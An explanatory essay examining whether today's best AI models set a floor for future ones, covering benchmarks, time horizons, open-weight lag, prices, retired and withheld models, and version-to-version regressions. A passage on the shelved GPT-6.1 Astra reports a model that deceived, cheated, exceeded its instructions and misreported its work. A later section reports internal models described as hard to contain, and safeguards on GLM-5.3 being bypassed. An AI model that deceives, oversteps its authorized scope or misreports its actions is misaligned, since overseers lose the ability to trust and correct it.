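# Whether today's best AI models set a lower bound on what future models will do

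## What does it mean to say that today's best models set a lower bound?

People who forecast AI or plan around it often treat the abilities of today's best models as a lower bound, or floor, that the abilities of later models will not fall below. For example, a firm may reorganize its contract work because it expects software that drafts a decent contract this year to draft one at least as good next year. Some of this reasoning is true almost by definition, but the rest depends on uncertain predictions about how companies will train their next products or how fast research will go.

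Most of these models are large language models, programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and then train further to follow instructions, write code and operate other software. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. In late 2026, one of them is Claude Fable 5.2, from the company Anthropic. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, had early access to it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he describes asking it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. Fable used the code of the keyboard's two control apps to work out how to change the key colors, and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

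A capability is something a model can do, given suitable instructions and tools. The usual evidence for one is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Anyone can use a benchmark to compare two models on the same problems. But the score reflects only a sample of what a model can do, because a benchmark covers only the problems that somebody thought to write down.

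### Mollick's rule

The popular form of the lower-bound reasoning comes from Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* (2024), whose fourth rule for working with AI is to assume that this is the worst AI you will ever use. Mollick meant it as practical advice. In a 2024 interview with Stanford Seed, a Stanford institute for entrepreneurs in emerging markets, Mollick justified the rule by saying that developers were still building so much. Mollick added that startups in particular seemed to be designing around the problems of that year's models, and asked why anyone would call that a bet on the future.

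Thirty months after the book came out, Mollick (2026) wrote in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* that the rule "has continued to be literally true at every moment since". OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly the best model in the world from early 2023 to early 2024, and twenty different models have held the lead since then. By Mollick's count, 180 models are now better than GPT-4 was at its release, and nineteen of those can run on a modern smartphone.

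This is good evidence that the top of the ranking has not dropped, but much weaker evidence about any particular task, because each of those 180 models could beat GPT-4 overall and still fail at something GPT-4 did well. The rule is also about the AI that "you" will use, and a person can lose access to a model that still exists or switch to a cheaper one.

### The field claim, the successor claim and the pace claim

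Mollick's rule bundles together three claims that can come apart.

The *field claim* is that anything some model can do now, at least one model will be able to do later. Write $S_m$ for the set of tasks that model $m$ solves, and $U_t$ for the union of these sets over every model that anyone has built up to date $t$. A new model can add tasks to the union but has no way of removing any, so for any later date $t'$,

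$$U_t \subseteq U_{t'}.$$

The union cannot shrink as long as somebody keeps the old models in working order. A model is a large file of numbers plus the software that runs it, and the file does not wear out. The field claim is therefore close to bookkeeping, at least for tasks that stay the same from year to year. (Answering questions about this week's news is a different task every week, and an old model with no means of looking things up gets worse at it.)

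The *successor claim* is that a new version of a model can do everything the version it replaces could do:

$$S_{\text{old}} \subseteq S_{\text{new}}.$$

The successor claim, that each new version of a model can do everything the previous one could, is not true by definition. Training produces a new set of weights, and no step in it copies the old skills over one by one. But the claim would be very useful if it held. The newest version would be able to do everything any earlier version could, so a company could delete its old models without losing any abilities.

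The *pace claim* is that future gains will come at least as fast as recent ones. Stating it requires a measure of how much a model can do and how quickly that amount grows, which sets and containment don't provide. It is also independent of the other claims. If progress stopped tomorrow and every new model solved exactly what the last one solved, the field claim and the successor claim would continue to hold, because a set contains itself, but the pace claim would be false.

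In March 2025, AI progress appeared to be slowing, though the best models were no less capable than before. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher who was about to join Anthropic, pointed out in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4.5, did only slightly better than GPT-4 on essentially every benchmark. Carlini thought models might plateau for several years, but also that they might surpass human experts at most intellectual work within three to five years. Carlini used the American space program as an example of a trend that broke. NASA's share of the federal budget rose tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. An observer in the 1960s could reasonably have expected a moon base, but the share then halved and never recovered.

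The lull in AI was short. In October 2026, Mollick said models had gone from terrible to superhuman at solving math problems in the thirty months since the first book. Carlini used the space example to show that progress can slow, but in spaceflight the level of ability also fell. When Carlini wrote, nobody had landed on the moon again in five decades. A whole industry can lose an ability when people stop paying to maintain it. The field claim is safer for AI than for spaceflight in large part because storing a file costs far less than maintaining a moon rocket.

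These definitions also depend on what counts as solving a task, because a model can succeed on one try and fail on the next. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, runs each model six times on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Deciding whether a task belongs in the set therefore requires a threshold, such as success on more than half of the tries. With that threshold, a task that the old model solves 55% of the time and the new one 45% of the time counts as lost, though the success rate has changed little.

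### An example with ten tasks

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. The old model solves tasks 1 to 6. Its replacement solves 1 to 5 and 7 to 9.

| | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| New model | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 8 |
| At least one of the two | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 9 |

The successor claim is false here because the new model can no longer do task 6, even though its score rises from 6 to 8 and most people would call it better. Someone who used the model only for task 6 is worse off after the upgrade. Researchers have measured such losses between versions of real models.

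The field claim still holds if somebody keeps the old model. Together, the two models solve nine tasks, one more than the new model solves alone, but solving all nine requires knowing to send task 6 to the old one. If the company deletes the old model and no other model solves task 6, the field claim fails too.

A reader could not have learned any of this from the scores alone. A rise from 6 to 8 out of 10 shows only that the new model misses two tasks, so it may have lost none, one, or two of the six that the old model solved. In general, if the old model solves $a$ tasks out of $N$ and the new model solves $b$, the number lost is at least $\max(0,\, a-b)$ and at most $\min(a,\, N-b)$. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, the score can rise from 60% to 80% even if the new model fails up to 200 items that the old model solved. The maximum possible loss shrinks as the new score approaches 100%.

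Two models are too few to test the pace claim, which compares one gain with the next. Add a third model that solves everything the second one did and task 10 as well. Its score is 9. It has lost nothing that the second model could do, but the gain is one task where the previous gain was two, so on this benchmark progress has slowed. (A score that is nearly full has little room left to rise, and part of the slowdown may come from the test.)

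### A lower bound is not a ceiling

When a model solves a task, it shows that current methods can solve it, but a failure shows only that one model, with one set of instructions and one computing budget, did not. For example, neither of the first two models solved task 10, but that did not show whether the third could.

People have often taken a current model's failure as a limit on future models. Carlini admits to having been fairly sure, around 2021, that a program trained to predict the next word would never write coherently for more than a few paragraphs, which turned out to be wrong. Other supposed limits had been partly overcome by early 2025. One was that a model could never outdo the material it learned from, but models trained on the chess games of weak players have played at a higher level than any game in their training data. Another was that a model cannot reason more than a fixed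 number of steps ahead because it does a fixed amount of computation per word. Letting it write out its intermediate steps before answering overcomes much of this limit.

Carlini argues that these limits were assumptions rather than laws. Physics explains why no tower or hot-air balloon will reach the moon, but nobody has a comparable explanation for why language models must stop at a given point. This is a reason to doubt confident claims about where the ceiling is, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. Carlini still expected something fundamental to get in the way of exponential growth eventually, but admitted to having no idea what it would be. A modest practical step is to keep a list of the tasks that today's models nearly manage and try them again on each new release.

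### What a model can do and what it will do

All three claims are about ability. Users see a model's behavior, and a model can fail to do something it is able to do. A model's propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Developers also restrict models in ways that block some uses, regardless of the model's propensity.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude 5 Fable, the first model of its "Mythos" class open to the public. Much of the earlier discussion of Mythos had been about its effect on software security. Mollick (2026), in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, tested Fable on everything except security, because its guardrails "essentially prevent it from being used for cybersecurity at all". Anyone who ran a hacking benchmark through the public product would probably have recorded a very low score. It would be a mistake to read that score as a loss of ability, and a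 serious one for anyone estimating what attackers might one day do with such a model.

Other cases are less clear. In November Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course website with tests. Mollick complained, and the second version was a children's game about ringing bells. Mollick judged the final site equivalent to months of human work. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but identified none of them itself. Mollick could not always tell whether a problem came from a difference in taste, a vague request or a real weakness in the model.

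Fable was able to do the task when a critical professor gave it feedback, but not from a single request. A statement about capability is incomplete unless it specifies how much help the model gets, and a comparison between an old model and a new one is fair only if both get the same help.

### Time horizons

The field claim and the successor claim need lists of tasks, while the pace claim needs a quantity that can grow. The one that forecasters have leaned on most is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model should succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve,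 an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. In symbols, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve falls. With $h$ at two hours and $\beta$ at 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

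*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced the measure, adapts the method from item response theory, a theory of examinations that relates a person's chance of answering a question correctly to the person's ability and the question's difficulty. METR uses the time a person needs to complete a task as a proxy for its difficulty. The two hours in a two-hour horizon therefore refer to human working time, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the model can do everything a person can do in two hours.

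The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for errors in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is thus more reliable than any single horizon estimate,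 though equal multiples need not represent equal gains in ability.

Horizons have also grown too long for METR's current tasks, which it warns give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

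Even a perfectly measured horizon would not settle the successor claim, because it comes from one curve that summarizes performance across all the tasks. If task 6 in the example takes a person ten minutes and tasks 7 to 9 take a day each, the new model's horizon can be far longer than the old model's even though the new model fails task 6, which the old one could do.

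## Once one model can do something, will people still be able to use that ability later?

The field claim is about whether some model, somewhere, can do a task. A person who wants the task done also needs access to that model. Write $A_t$ for the set of tasks that at least one publicly available model solves on date $t$. Every public model is also an existing model, so

$$A_t \subseteq U_t.$$

$A_t$ can shrink when a company switches off a model, unlike $U_t$, which covers every model ever built. But going by benchmark scores, the public has kept access to nearly every ability it once had.

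### Storage, imitation and competition

Storing even a very large model costs little. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At half a byte per parameter, a common degree of compression, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it is harder, because the computers have to hold all the parameters in fast memory. A top consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes, so Kimi K3 would need more than forty of them. A company that stops offering a model therefore frees up expensive chips, but it saves almost nothing more by deleting the file.

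Even if every copy of a model disappeared, other developers could probably build something comparable, because know-how spreads through published papers and staff who change jobs. It may also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies accuse Chinese developers of catching up this way.

The columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, writes that suspicions of distillation grew when Chinese developers released no flagship models for about two months, just after American companies had tightened their defenses against it. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3's gains came from the company's own changes to the network design and training algorithm. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored close to the best American models, and 佘 takes this as a counterexample to the view that Chinese models depend entirely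 on distillation. It is only a modest counterexample because, as Maier explains, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and mostly added further training, so anything K3 had absorbed from other companies' models would have carried over.

Competition also provides some insurance, because models from different companies have similar scores. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart on that index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), reported similarly close scores on a different index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with Opus 5.5 at 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini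 4 Argon at 53.

Suppose four companies offer an ability, and each has a one-in-five chance of withdrawing it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that all four withdraw it is $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. If they all react to the same event, such as a new law or an alarming discovery, the chance could be close to 20%. Competition therefore protects well against one company's commercial whims and much less well against a shared fear. (For any given task, the number of real substitutes may also be smaller than four.)

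### Copies that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the strongest protection against withdrawal, since anyone can download one, keep it and run it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that after release, the developer permanently loses the power to withdraw the model, ban users or watch for misuse. Users therefore get a dependable base that the developer can't change or retire.

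Open-weight models are somewhat behind the best closed ones, which companies offer only through their own services. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index designed for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

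The lag grows each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days, so Raschka's figures show no clear narrowing since 2024.

The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index from January to May 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. In cybersecurity, the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

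| What the comparison covers | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best at each date | 4 months on average |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months |
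| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |

These lags give a rough idea of how much ability the public could lose. By Raschka's measure, if every closed model had vanished on December 3, the best remaining model would have been at the level closed models reached on September 1. The loss would probably be larger in daily work. Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading closed models did best on well-defined work like coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even there.

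### What it costs to use an old ability

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen fast. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of math, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the cost has dropped by about 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold per year ($0.53^4 \approx 0.08$).

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 75% at about $0.30 per question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold per year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold per year two years later. This may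 be because the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until others match it.

The price of a given level of ability falls after models first reach it, but estimates of how fast vary a lot with the method and the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that it fell by a factor of roughly five to ten per year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found no clear decline in the price of the newest models, whereas prices for the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years. So customers pay much less for last year's ability, but those who always want the best model should not expect prices to fall.

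Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price of a given model barely falls over time. Customers save money almost entirely by switching to a newer model with an equal score, but the newer model may fail at the one thing they needed. Zhu also could not establish that the price per completed task is falling. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and models that reason at length before answering use many more tokens.

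The price per completed task has clearly fallen for some kinds of work. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later that performed about as well on short cybersecurity tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. These were probably the easier tasks, however.

Part of the general decline in prices may not last. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so customers may be paying less than the service costs to provide. Prices could rise if that subsidy ended. Open weights limit this risk because users can pay for the computing directly. Small models also help. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card in August 2025 matched the best models from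 at most a year earlier.

### Abilities that companies withheld

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly in handling tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. It also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, of staying within its authorized scope and of reporting what it had done, according to *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala,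 2026).

OpenAI shelved the model because of how it tended to behave, but the decision also kept its abilities from the public. Users kept the abilities they already had, since GPT-6 Astra was already out. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in the newsletter *AI #195*. People outside the company cannot check whether the later model can do everything the shelved one could.

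Anthropic handles the problem by giving different people different versions. It announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and described them as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An approved security firm and an unapproved hobbyist can therefore get different abilities from the same weights on the same day. Strictly, $A_t$ should be indexed by person as well as date.

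Moonshot could not use this approach for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to give the weights away. Maier reports that Moonshot instead measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) and deliberately reduced that ability before publication. Every downloaded copy starts with the reduced ability, but further training might or might not easily restore it. AISI warns that people with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, but that training leaves the underlying skill in place, whereas Moonshot's reduction may not.

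If one company withholds a model, it may only delay wider access to what the model can do. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic limited the model to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In July, AISI cautioned that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made. By September, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

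Anthropic competes with Zhipu and favors restricting such models, so its assessment calls for some caution. Epoch AI's results support that assessment but show a remaining gap. On its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 scores 160 and Mythos Preview 165, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have since reached 171. Epoch AI also had GLM-5.3 turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. The restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months before a broadly similar ability was available to anyone with enough hardware.

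The latest restrictions cover discoveries as well as models. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses they had found, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The first announcements had prompted Raschka to calculate the open-weight lag, but a lag of three months on general benchmarks may be a poor guide to how soon an open model could repeat original research of this kind.

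### Retired models and faulty service

GPT-4o was well behind the best models by the time OpenAI retired it, but many users fought to keep it. OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back for paying customers within days after an outcry. In February 2026 OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for good, after saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still a large group, and many of them protested again.

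Most of the protesters cared about GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and a newer model's higher test scores did not make up for losing them. If newer models could write the same way when asked, users had lost a default style rather than an ability. But the weights were private, so nobody outside OpenAI could keep a copy of GPT-4o or compare it with newer models to find out.

A model can get worse for its users while its weights stay the same. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three overlapping faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September of that year. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another inserted Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were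 reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Anthropic fixed the faults within weeks, so they are weak evidence against an ability lasting for years. They do show that people can rely on a stored model's abilities only if someone runs it correctly. A user who sees a sudden decline usually cannot tell whether the company has changed the model, restricted it or misconfigured a server.

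### Models that stay inside the company

Public rankings leave out the models that companies use only internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They say that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. They also say that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

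The sources are anonymous, and alarmed employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But there is public evidence that the internal models are very strong. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Mills also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs.

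Public models give a safe lower bound on what AI can do, but it may be far too low because companies may have more capable models they haven't released. For the same reason, estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones are too short. Raschka starts counting when a closed model becomes public, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open-weight model that matches it three months after the release is actually six months behind.

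According to the same report, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, so people outside the companies may not be able to use these abilities. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. Mills also describes a middle course, in which companies would offer products for science, math or business without giving the public general access to the underlying models.

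How long an ability could stay internal depends partly on how much open-weight developers rely on distillation, which is disputed. A rival cannot train on the outputs of a model that only its developer can use. If open-weight developers rely heavily on distillation, a move to internal-only models would slow them down, and some abilities might stay inside one or two companies for years. If they rely mostly on their own methods, they would still develop the same abilities, only later. Kimi K3.1 Pro is some evidence for the second possibility, but Moonshot developed it while strong American models were still on the market, so it doesn't show what would happen if those models were no longer available.

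### Keeping, affording and offering

An ability stays available if someone keeps the model's weights, can afford to run them, and is allowed and willing to offer them. With a closed model, one company usually controls all of this. OpenAI could presumably have stored and run both GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-4o, but it judged Astra unfit for release and decided to stop offering GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

Thousands of people can keep copies of an open-weight model, and any of them with enough hardware can run it. But a government could forbid companies to host a particular model. Law-abiding businesses would then lose access to it, while criminals with a copy would keep using it. Harmful abilities may therefore persist more reliably than useful ones, which generally need a legal supplier.

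A business that relies on AI for one task can keep that ability by finding an open-weight model that does the task well today, saving the weights and the software that runs them, and pricing the hardware. The model would be some months behind the best, but its developer could not later take the ability away.

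## Does each new model do everything the last one did?

Nobody can check the successor claim, that a new version of a model can do everything the old one could, against every possible task. Researchers check it on benchmarks instead, by comparing the two versions' answers item by item. A *negative flip* is an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The *negative flip rate* is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong:

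$$\text{negative flip rate} = \Pr(\text{new wrong} \mid \text{old right}).$$

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the old model answers 800 correctly. The new model gets 40 of those 800 wrong, a negative flip rate of 5%, and correctly answers 100 of the 200 the old model missed. It scores $800 - 40 + 100 = 860$, so accuracy rises from 80% to 86% despite the 40 lost answers.

Some researchers divide the losses by all 1,000 questions instead, which gives 4%. The weaker the old model, the further apart the two figures are.

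### Flip rates between small open-weight models

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured flips for six updates within four families of open-weight models. All the models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each answered every item once, always choosing the most probable next token, so a rerun should give the same answer. The update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 was such a large jump that Sheng and Lu treat it separately. The other five had these negative flip rates:

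| Update | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | GPQA (multiple choice) | GSM8K (school math) | MATH (harder math) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | 29.3% | 41.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 29.1% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | 28.3% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | 27.4% | 44.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
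| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | 24.7% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

Average accuracy rose in all five updates, by 4 to 20 percentage points, but on every benchmark each new model got some questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly. For example, Qwen 2.5 correctly answered that the blue whale is the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen 3 answered the howler monkey. The worst case was Mistral on MATH, where the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved, even though its accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

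These rates probably overstate the losses between frontier models. Sheng and Lu turned off step-by-step reasoning in models that had it as a separate mode, and they made the models answer the multiple-choice tests immediately. The rates also tend to be low where the new model is strong, because a high score leaves little room for losses.

The old model's confidence in an answer can help predict whether an update will break it, but how well depends on the task. Sheng and Lu measured how often a randomly chosen answer that the update broke had a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen one that it kept, where 50% is chance. The rate was 74% to 84% on MMLU-Pro, depending on the update, but only 44% to 64% on HumanEval. The new model's own confidence was the best predictor on multiple choice and school math. On harder math and code, adding a measure of how differently the two versions rated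 the same text helped more often. No signal worked for every task and every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

### A newer grader is not always a better one

Companies and researchers now use language models to grade other work, and many write a grading prompt once and reuse it with each new model. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested that practice on search results in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They kept the prompts fixed and ran successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. Each model read a query and a passage and graded the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. A grade counted as correct if it matched a human assessor's.

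With a short grading prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but the upgrade had a loss rate of 5.7%. The loss rate was 6.7% for moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and 21.8% for moving back. Yu and colleagues describe these rates as shares of the first model's correct judgments, but they match the accuracies in the same paper only as shares of all judgments. For example, Llama's accuracy rose by about 15 points, which is 21.8 minus 6.7. As shares of the first model's correct judgments, the losses are about 11% for Gemini, 29% for Llama 3 to 3.1, and 57% for Llama 3.1 to 3.

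The Llama figures deserve even less weight because Llama 3 matched the human grade only about 23% of the time, no better than picking one of four grades at random. Many of its "correct" judgments were therefore probably luck, and losing them meant little loss of ability. The Gemini loss is harder to dismiss, because the older model was right about half the time.

Developers often cut the price of old models when a new one comes out. A customer who switches back to save money usually loses more correct answers than they lost by upgrading. But some updates are worse for a given job. Accuracy with the short prompt fell from about 58% for GPT-4o mini to about 37% for GPT-5 mini.

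### Telling a loss from noise

A model that gets every item right 90% of the time will "lose" 10% of its correct answers if someone merely runs it again. Nothing about the model has changed. More generally, if the model succeeds on item $i$ with probability $p_i$, the share of right answers that should turn wrong on a rerun is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

A second model that always succeeds on 90% of the items and always fails on the rest also scores 90%, but none of its right answers turn wrong on a rerun. The amount of noise to expect therefore can't be worked out from the score, only by running the old model at least twice. If a rerun of the old model in the 1,000-question example also turned 40 right answers wrong, the 40 that turned wrong after the update would be no evidence of decline.

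*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made this comparison for an opinion survey. Between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 27% of the answers changed. Running the March version twice changed 2.8% of them, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%, so most of the difference came from the update. Yu and colleagues also repeated their Gemini runs three times, and accuracy varied by less than 0.1%. This suggests that the totals are reliable, but it is weaker evidence about individual judgments, because losses and gains can cancel out.

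A statistical test can help, but it is easy to misread. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 three times under identical settings on 45 hard tasks, then compared other settings with those runs using McNemar's test. This test uses only the items whose result changed and checks whether the split between losses and gains is too lopsided to be chance. With a year-old release of the surrounding software, Opus 5 passed 34 tasks, against 35 or 36 in the control runs, so there was no sign of a real difference. In the 1,000-question example, 40 losses against 100 gains would easily be statistically significant, but that would show only that the new model is better overall, and some or all of the 40 losses could still be real.

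Lucky guesses add another kind of noise. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) correct for them by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the $k$ options. If the old model's accuracy is $a$, it gets $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions right by luck. Multiplying this share by the new model's error rate gives the share of questions that should go from right to wrong through luck alone.

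The correction makes a large difference to Sheng and Lu's results. GPQA has four options, and Qwen 2.5 got 33% of its questions right, so about two-thirds of its right answers were lucky by this reckoning. Luck predicts that 14% of all questions should turn from right to wrong in the update to Qwen 3, and 14% did. In the other four updates luck predicts even more losses than occurred, so the alarming GPQA column contains no clear evidence of lost knowledge. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options, which leaves less room for luck. There it explains roughly 4 of the 12 points that Qwen lost. (Real models do not guess uniformly, and two versions of one model may well share the same bad guesses, so the correction is rough.)

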